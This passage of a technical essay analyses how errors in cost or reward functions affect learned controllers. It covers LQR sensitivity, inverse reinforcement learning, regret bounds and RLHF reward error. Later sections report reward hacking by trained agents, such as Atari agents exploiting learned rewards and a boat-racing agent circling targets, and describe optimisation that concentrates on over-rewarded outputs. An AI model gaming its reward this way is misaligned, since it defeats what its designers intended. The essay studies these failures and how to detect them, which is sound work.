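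Discounting also helps the attack succeed. Without noise, both the true and the falsified costs are zero at the origin. At (1, 0, -1), the true cost is 2 per step and the falsified cost is 0.58, so staying there is worse than staying at the origin even under the falsified cost. The learner still steers there because the falsified cost rewards the outward movement immediately and the discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of later costs. An engineer could detect this attack by comparing the long-run average recorded cost with the old controller's, or by measuring the cost independently at the resting point.

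### Costs inferred from behaviour

An analyst who infers cost weights from an operator's actions needs a model of how the operator chooses those actions. An error in that model distorts the inferred weights even if the data are perfect.

The next table uses the scalar example, with an operator who wants to minimise x² + u². The analyst fixes R = 1 and assumes that the operator has a correct model of the system and minimises the long-run average cost. The last column shows the extra true cost of a controller designed with the inferred weight.

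| What the operator does | Gain | Inferred Q | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts optimally | -0.618 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Pushes 10% too hard | -0.680 | 1.44 | 0.7% |
| Believes that A is 1.1 | -0.703 | 1.67 | 1.3% |
| Considers only the next state | -0.500 | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| Discounts by half at each step | -0.414 | 0.29 | 10% |

If the operator misjudges the dynamics by 10%, the inferred weight changes by 67% but the cost rises by only 1.3%. The increase is small because the controller reproduces the operator's gain, which was close to optimal. It may not stay small when the analyst applies the inferred cost function to another system, which is the usual reason for inferring a cost function instead of copying the behaviour.

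Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the operator model are harmless. The stricter version of their test requires the inferred reward to always rank policies in the same order as the true reward. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. A common alternative assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. It tolerates a wrong estimate of how random the choices are, but not a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. The proofs are for finite sets of states and actions, though the table shows the same weaknesses in a linear system. The test is pass-or-fail, so it does not distinguish an error that raises the cost by 1% from one that lets the state drift away.

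Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the difference between a demonstrator's assumed and actual behaviour by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their first theorem shows that for any problem with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the assumed one for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely to happen by accident.

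Their second theorem gives an upper bound for smoother cases:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Here c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action curves as the reward parameters change. The bound requires a minimum curvature in every state. In simulated tasks and a test with human demonstrations, small errors in the behaviour model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

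The second theorem does not apply directly to an LQR operator. At x = 0 the optimal input is zero for every cost of the form Qx² + Ru², so actions there carry no information about Q and the curvature is zero. Averaging over states would avoid this, but the average curvature falls as the gain approaches -1. At K = -0.95 it is several thousand times smaller than at K = -0.618, so a bound of this type would be correspondingly weaker. Kalman's inverse problem showed the same sensitivity.

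Jin and colleagues tested one such error in the simulation described earlier by fitting both the correct model and one that treats the observed actions as parts of a single plan, although the expert replans at every step. With exact observations and the horizon shortened to 4 or 2 steps, the wrong model's mean prediction errors were 0.33 and 0.79, about twice those of the correct model. The wrong model also failed to reproduce the training actions exactly, which would have shown an analyst that something was wrong. With 5% noise added to the actions, the errors were 0.18 and 0.34 for the wrong model and 0.14 and 0.35 for the correct one. Noise can therefore hide the misfit that would reveal a wrong model, though these figures come from a single simulated run.

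Some methods do not try to recover the operator's preferences. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) lets the analyst choose R and then looks for a Q that gives the expert's gain. This is enough for imitation, but the weights may be misleading. Suppose an operator controls two separate copies of the scalar system, each with a gain of -0.618. If the analyst chooses an R with off-diagonal entries of 0.5, the matching Q has them too. These entries make the operator appear to care about a relationship between the two systems, but they come entirely from the analyst's choice of R.

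Richer observations can remove some of this freedom. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the state, control and terminal weights together from the optimal gain at every moment of a finite horizon. But uniqueness depends on the operator model. In the table above, fixing R already makes the inferred Q unique, yet four of the five values are wrong.

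### Checks to run on a learned controller

The order matters, because a failure near the top makes the later figures meaningless.

1. Find out which control laws produced the records. If there was only one, and it had no exploration, the data cannot determine Q and R separately. Collect more data before designing a new gain.

2. Scale the columns of both regressions to equal size and compute their condition numbers. If the condition number is large, find the combination of weights that the data barely determine, change the weights along it and recompute the gain. The uncertainty matters only if the gain or the regret changes noticeably.

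3. Refit the cost with linear and cross terms, and test whether the residuals still depend on products of states and inputs. Check that each recorded cost belongs to the right time step. If the cross terms are real, keep them in the design.

4. Inspect the eigenvalues of the fitted Q and R before any automatic repair. If the program has set a negative eigenvalue of Q to zero, check that every mode that does not die out by itself still affects the cost.

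5. Compute the eigenvalues of L for the fitted model and for other values of A and B that the data allow. Do this even if the solver reports success, especially if the objective is discounted.

6. Refit the model and the cost on resampled blocks of consecutive records, and solve the Riccati equation each time. Evaluate the original controller under each refitted model and cost, and compare it with the best controller for that pair. This gives a range for the regret that includes sampling error, but not a bias shared by all the records.

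7. Calculate where the system will settle. For u = Kx + k, the resting point is (I - L)^(-1)Bk. Ask someone who knows the plant whether it should be there, because a correct gain says nothing about the target.

8. Measure the true cost independently on a sample of records, including some near the resting point. Then compare the long-run average costs of the new controller and a trusted old one, without discounting.

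9. Find the range of input gains and delays over which the loop stays stable. If the controller estimates the state, test the complete loop with its filter.

10. If the cost came from behaviour, infer it again under other plausible assumptions about the operator's horizon, discounting and beliefs about the system. Design a controller for each inferred cost on the system where it will run. If they differ substantially, get direct evidence about the cost, for example by asking the operator to choose between simulated outcomes.

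## When the true objective is not a quadratic cost

The earlier guarantees depend on four features of the linear-quadratic problem. At each step the controller minimises a strongly convex function of the input (one whose curvature never falls below some positive number), so a small error in the cost changes the chosen input only slightly. The dynamics are linear, so the same gain applies in every state. The true cost is quadratic, so the design cost can be wrong only in its weights. Finally, the regret bounds based on relative error require that error to be small wherever the controller may take the system. Many learned controllers lack one or more of these features, and the effect on the guarantees depends on which are missing.

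### A choice among separate options

When the system has finitely many states and the controller picks from a finite list of inputs, such as the settings of a switch, there is no curvature to limit how far a cost error can move the optimal input. A guarantee still exists if the design cost ĉ is within e of the true cost c at every state and input.

With discount factor β, the error in a policy's total cost is at most e + βe + β²e + ..., which adds up to e/(1 - β). Write J and Ĵ for total cost under c and ĉ, π for the truly optimal policy and π̂ for the policy that is optimal under ĉ. Then

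J(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e/(1 - β) ≤ Ĵ(π) + e/(1 - β) ≤ J(π) + 2e/(1 - β).

The regret is therefore at most 2e/(1 - β), or 2e per step under the average-cost objective. Langlois makes this argument in a forum post, *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, and Langlois examines how strong this effect is when the measure is only slightly wrong.

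The proof also works under a weaker assumption, that the design cost doesn't overstate the true cost by much where π goes or understate it by much where π̂ goes. Errors where neither policy goes are harmless. The comparison policy π need not be optimal, so it can be a trusted existing controller. If a designer is unsure of the cost in a region that the trusted controller doesn't visit, it is better to set the cost too high than too low.

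An example with one state and two inputs shows how the policy responds to errors in the design cost. The true costs of the inputs are 1 and 1.1 per step. If the design cost overstates the first and understates the second by 0.049 each, the controller still chooses the first input and the regret is zero. If the errors are 0.051, the design costs are 1.051 and 1.049, so the controller always chooses the second input and incurs an extra cost of 0.1 at every step. With β = 0.9, the total regret is 1.0 and the bound is 1.02.

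In a finite problem with a unique best policy, a small enough error does no harm. But a designer who doesn't know the gap in cost between the two best policies can't tell whether the error is small enough, and has to assume a gap just under 2e. The guaranteed bound on the loss then shrinks only in proportion to the error, not to its square as in the linear-quadratic problem.

A forum summary of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the jump geometrically. A policy's cost is the average cost of all combinations of state and input, weighted by the share of time the policy spends in each. The achievable sets of shares form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Changing the cost changes the direction of steepest descent, but the optimum stays at the same corner until another corner has a lower cost, then jumps there. In the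 scalar example, by contrast, the achievable pairs of state variance and squared effort form a smooth curve as K varies, so the optimum moves gradually along the curve as the cost changes.

Relative error is the right measure for quadratic costs such as the one in the scalar example, where the uniform bound is no use. If Q is wrong by 0.0001, the error in the stage cost is 0.0001x², which has no upper limit because Gaussian noise can push the state arbitrarily far. Even if the state stayed within 10 of its target, an error of 0.1 in Q would give e = 10 and a bound of 20 per step, while the actual regret is about 0.0008.

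### Error that is small only on average

Nobody can check a learned cost at every state and input. What a designer usually has is an average error on test data.

When the true cost is quadratic and the data are varied, a quadratic cost that fits the data well also fits well everywhere, because it has so few free weights. In the scalar example, if x and u are independent standard normal variables and the fitted cost has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, neither weight can be off by more than 0.0061.

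That inference fails when the true cost has another form. Suppose the true cost is x² + u² plus a penalty of 10,000 for every step on which the state is more than 4 from its target and so hits a wall. An analyst collects 1,000 records under K = -0.618 with slight exploration. About four times out of five, no record includes a collision, and the regression returns Q = R = 1 with no residual error. The resulting controller has a true average cost of 3.80, of which 2.18 comes from collisions on 0.022% of steps. A controller with K = -1, which cancels the whole deviation at each step, would have an average cost of 2.63.

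More records would reveal the wall, but they wouldn't remove the general problem. A learned reward can have low error on the data distribution and still produce a policy with large regret, which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls an error-regret mismatch. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but also that for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a mismatch can occur.

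The two statements are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the data distribution. In a finite problem, suppose every state-input pair makes up at least a fraction m of the data. If the average absolute error is ε, the error at any pair is at most ε/m, and the uniform bound limits the regret to 2ε/(m(1 - β)). For a fixed data distribution, this bound goes to zero as ε does. But if 1,000 pairs are equally common, an average error of 0.001 still allows an error of 1 at one of them.

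A learned cost with a small average error can still produce a poor controller if it is wrong about an input that is rare in the data. Suppose the usual input costs 1 per step, a rare input costs 10, and the rare input makes up 0.1% of the data. If the learned cost is exact for the usual input but assigns 0.9 to the rare one, its average error is 0.0091, less than 1% of the average cost. The controller that minimises this learned cost uses the rare input at every step, so its true cost is 10 per step instead of 1.

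Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formula that connects the two halves. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a language model is trained to maximise a reward learned from people's preferences. Their lemma bounds how far the learned reward misjudges a policy:

misjudgement ≤ coverage coefficient × root-mean-square error on the training data.

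The coverage coefficient is the root mean square, over the data, of the ratio between how often the policy produces each case and how often the data contain it. In the example, the new policy uses the rare input 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, so the coefficient is √(0.001 × 1,000²) = 31.6. Multiplying this by the root-mean-square error of 0.288 gives 9.1, which equals the gap between the real cost of 10 and the predicted 0.9.

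A bound on regret must also include the same product for the best policy, because the learned cost may be inaccurate for that policy too. Here the product adds 0.29, which brings the bound to 9.4, compared with an actual regret of 9.

The formula is exact in this case but hard to use in advance, because its coefficient depends on the policy, which doesn't exist until after the optimisation. The coefficient is infinite if the policy produces anything the data could never contain. Tang and colleagues also point out that people's pairwise preferences typically don't reveal the squared reward error directly.

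RLHF usually penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and a reference policy. This discourages large coefficients, but *The Perils* shows that similar problems persist with such penalties. In the example, with a penalty of weight λ and the data's own mix of inputs as the reference, the best policy chooses each input with probability proportional to its share of the data times exp(-learned cost/λ). At λ = 1, a learned cost of 0.9 for the rare input does no damage, because the input stays rare. If its learned cost is -9, however, the controller uses it 96% of the time, even though the average error on the data is still only 0.019.

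A larger λ would prevent this, but it would also prevent large improvements. Linear-quadratic controllers can fail in the same way if the records come from a single control law, because a cost that switches the controller off can then fit the records perfectly.

### Valuing the means as well as the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an error that arises naturally when people specify or teach a reward. The reward function may give credit both to terminal goals, which someone wants for their own sake, and to instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching the terminal ones.

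Their example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, -1 at the instrumental goal and a large value g at the terminal goal. The agent can stay or move. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability p, and a move from there reaches the terminal goal. The agent then returns to the common state. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but it can't stay at the terminal goal.

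The best policy always moves. It spends a fraction 1/(1 + 2p) of its time in the common state and p/(1 + 2p) in each of the other two states, so its average reward is p(g - 1)/(1 + 2p). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning -1 per step.

Now let the design reward be a weighted average,

(1 - b) × true reward + b × value,

where a state's value is the total future reward it leads to under the best policy, measured relative to the average. This is the counterpart of the cost-to-go with its sign reversed. Marklund and colleagues call b the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed b above zero, however small, the optimal policy for the design reward is the worst policy for the true one, provided that g is large enough and p small enough. The conditions in their proof are p < b/3 and g > 9/b², which for b = 0.1 means p below 0.033 and g above 900.

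Those conditions are conservative. The next table gives the exact point at which the policy changes in two cases, found by comparing the design reward for staying at the instrumental goal with the average design reward for always moving. The reward error is the largest error over the three states, after adding the constant that minimizes it.

| p | g | Conflation at which the policy changes | Reward error | Best average reward | Regret | Uniform bound on regret |
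|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 20 | 12.6% | 1.19 | 1.12 | 2.12 | 2.38 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.50 | 9.79 | 10.79 | 11.01 |

Below the threshold, conflation costs nothing. Just above it, the agent gives up the whole of its average reward and one unit more.

Whether this error counts as small depends on the norm. In the second case the largest error, 5.50, is 0.55% of the range of true rewards, which runs from -1 to 1,000. The average error also looks small on data from a well-behaved agent, which is at the instrumental goal on only 1% of steps. It is 0.11 per step, about 1% of the average reward. But 5.50 is more than half of the 9.79 that the best policy can earn. The uniform bound of 2e holds and is nearly exact, so the example is consistent with Langlois's result. It also shows that dividing an error by the largest reward can mislead, because the terminal reward is rarely available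 and so is a poor guide to what a policy can earn.

Conflation does much less harm in the scalar linear-quadratic example than in the three-state example. The scalar system's cost-to-go is 1.618x², so b = 0.1 gives design weights Q = 1.062 and R = 0.9. The gain changes from -0.618 to -0.646, and the true cost rises by 0.15%. Even complete conflation (b = 1) gives K = -1 and raises the cost by only 24%. In this system, the state with the lowest cost also has the best prospects, whereas in the three-state example the agent can stay indefinitely in a state with excellent prospects without ever using them.

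The telescoping terms from the inverse problem also add the value of the present state to the cost, but they are harmless because they subtract the value of the next state. Under the average-reward objective, an agent that stays in the same state therefore gains nothing from them. Conflation adds the value without subtracting that of the next state.

Common methods of learning a reward can produce this error. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards earned within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip ends. If both clips start in the same state and consist of a single transition, the reward for the starting state cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. With unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, the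 learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so conflation is complete. In the three-state example with p = 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal for any g above 1.08.

Longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes an alternative that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and estimates reward and value together. This addresses the mismatch in the choice model but may not remove it completely, and in the three-state example even a small remaining mismatch could matter.

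### Nonlinear dynamics

For a nonlinear system, no Riccati equation gives the optimal policy, and the best input may change abruptly from one state to the next. Consider a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left at a cost of 10 or on the right at a cost of 10.2. If the design cost is 1% too high on the left and 1% too low on the right, the robot goes right, and its true cost is 2% above the optimum. The general bound for relative error still holds and limits the increase to 2.02%. The quadratic bound, which would give 0.01%, doesn't apply.

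Lin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, recover some of the linear theory by assuming that such jumps do not occur. They require a unique optimal input at each state and a cost-to-go with continuous second derivatives. They also assume that the optimal controllers keep the state within a bounded region, which rules out Gaussian noise. They study errors in the dynamics and treat the cost as exact.

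In continuous time, their running cost is at least α1‖x‖² + α2‖u‖², and the model's error in dx/dt is at most c1‖x‖ + c2‖u‖. Let V0 be the optimal cost-to-go according to the model, and let Λ be a number such that the gradient of V0 is never longer than Λ‖x‖. The controller designed for the model then stabilises the real system if

c1Λ + c2²Λ²/(4α2) < α1.

The proof follows V0 along the real trajectory. With an exact model, V0 falls at a rate equal to the running cost. Model error can slow that fall, but the condition prevents the error from reversing it.

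The same argument applies when the cost is wrong but the model is exact. The design cost-to-go then falls at a rate equal to the design running cost, whatever the true cost is. As in the linear case, a wrong cost alone can't destabilise the loop if it penalises every deviation and the design problem meets the smoothness assumptions.

For performance, let V be the cost that the controller actually incurs from a given starting state. The bound is

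V - V0 ≤ ½κ²Θ + ½κ√Θ √(κ²Θ + 4V0),

where κ is the larger of c1√(2/α1) and c2√(2/α2). Θ is the squared length of V0's gradient, added up over time along the trajectory that the worst allowed model error would produce. A system with a steep cost-to-go is therefore more sensitive, since a small push off course costs more there. For small errors the bound is close to κ√(ΘV0), so it is proportional to the error.

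This is consistent with the quadratic regret of linear-quadratic control, because V - V0 is the difference between the actual cost and the cost that the model predicted, not the regret. A continuous-time version of the scalar example shows the difference. The model is dx/dt = u, the running cost is ½(x² + u²), and the optimal input is u = -x, with V0 = 0.5x². If the real system is dx/dt = 0.1x + u, the controller's cost is 0.556x², which is 11% more than predicted. The best controller for the real system would have a cost of 0.552x², so the regret is only about 0.6%.

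The bound on V - V0 in this case is 0.117x², roughly twice the true 0.056x² and much tighter than most of the Riccati bounds for the discrete-time example. The stability condition is less tight, allowing a coefficient on x of only up to 0.5 although the loop remains stable up to 1. Lin and colleagues also bound the weighted squared difference between the model's controller and the best one, added up over time. That bound is 0.456x², about 80 times the true value, because it shrinks in proportion to the error while the true value shrinks with the square of the error.

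For linear systems with quadratic costs, their result becomes a bound on the change in P:

‖change in P‖ ≤ 2κ√(‖S‖ ‖P0‖) for small errors,

where P0 is the model's Riccati solution and S solves a Lyapunov equation for the model's closed loop, with P0² in place of the stage cost. In the example this allows a change of 2.83 times the error in A, and the true factor is 1. The proof as written limits only how far P can rise, so the step to a norm needs a matching lower bound. In a simulated system with two states, they varied the model error and found that the change in P grew almost exactly in proportion to it, with a fitted exponent of 1.02.

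Their nonlinear test has two states and a known optimal controller. The model's drift coefficients were wrong by 15% and its input coefficients by 20%, and the performance and controller bounds held across the whole region. In a separate comparison, trajectories converged from three starting points when the model error met the stability condition, and diverged when a larger error violated it. One divergent case doesn't show that the condition is close to exact, and the linear example suggests that it often isn't.

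### Trained agents and the search for errors

Trained agents have shown the behaviour that the three-state example predicts. Marklund and colleagues discuss agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but the learned reward rises as it climbs, and it stays on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moves back and forth beneath a window where a suspect is hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumps and misses, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, in which the learned reward seems to give credit for almost catching him.

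Hand-written rewards have failed in similar ways. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting intermediate targets drove in circles to hit the same ones repeatedly and never finished the lap. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances. With an equal penalty for moving away, the rewards would have telescoped, and circling would have earned nothing.

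These cases show that the failure happens in practice, but they are weaker evidence about how small an error can cause it, because the accounts describe what the agents did and don't measure the error in the reward. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards. They identify two warning signs: states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and states the agent can visit often that have good prospects but poor reward.

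*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a critical point and then makes it worse. The paper proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline, and gives bounds on the regret.

The scalar example shows a mild version of this. As the gain K is strengthened from -0.2 to -0.916, the optimum for a design weight of 10, the true cost falls from 2.89 to 1.618, then rises to 1.85. Stopping at the minimum would lower the final cost by about 13%, but even fully optimising the wrong cost leaves the controller far better than it was at the start. Strong convexity limits the decline in performance here, whereas in a finite problem only the size of the error limits it.

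A comment on the forum version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objects to treating the subject as a matter of approximation at all, because the optimiser creates the conditions under which the approximation fails. Its example is Soviet nail factories that were rewarded for the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. On this view, the reward was a reasonable approximation for ordinary production until the factories changed what they made.

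*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same process statistically. A learned reward can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons but too high for some outputs, and optimisation can concentrate on those outputs. The optimised policy may then favour outputs that were rare or absent in the data.

I think this objection is right about learned rewards in general, but much less worrying for a quadratic cost fitted to varied data. The search for errors can only exploit regions where the cost is badly wrong in relative terms. If the quadratic form has been verified and has only a few weights, a small error in the fit leaves no such regions, whereas a flexible function fitted to a narrow set of behaviours leaves many. The uniform bound holds in both cases, but in the second nobody can show that e is small.

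An error may also do harm without changing the optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. Suppose a bad output has a learned reward above the current policy's average but below that of the best output. A perfect optimiser would still choose the best output, but a policy that learns gradually may move towards the bad one and stall near it, so true performance improves slowly. The regret bounds don't capture this effect because they compare only optimal policies. The paper also argues that some errors can help, so accuracy alone isn't a sufficient measure of a learned reward.

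The designer should look for errors in the learned cost where the optimised policy goes, if those are the errors that do the most harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses a method that repeatedly optimises the current reward, collects feedback on trajectories from the resulting policy and a reference policy, and corrects the reward. Under the paper's assumptions, and whether or not the dynamics are known, the method's cumulative regret matches, up to constant factors, the bounds for an earlier method that chooses the most uncertain pair of policies to compare. In the example with the rare input, the measured cost of one step under the new policy would be 10, while the learned cost predicts 0.9. If the plant can survive that step, a single trial is enough to expose the error.
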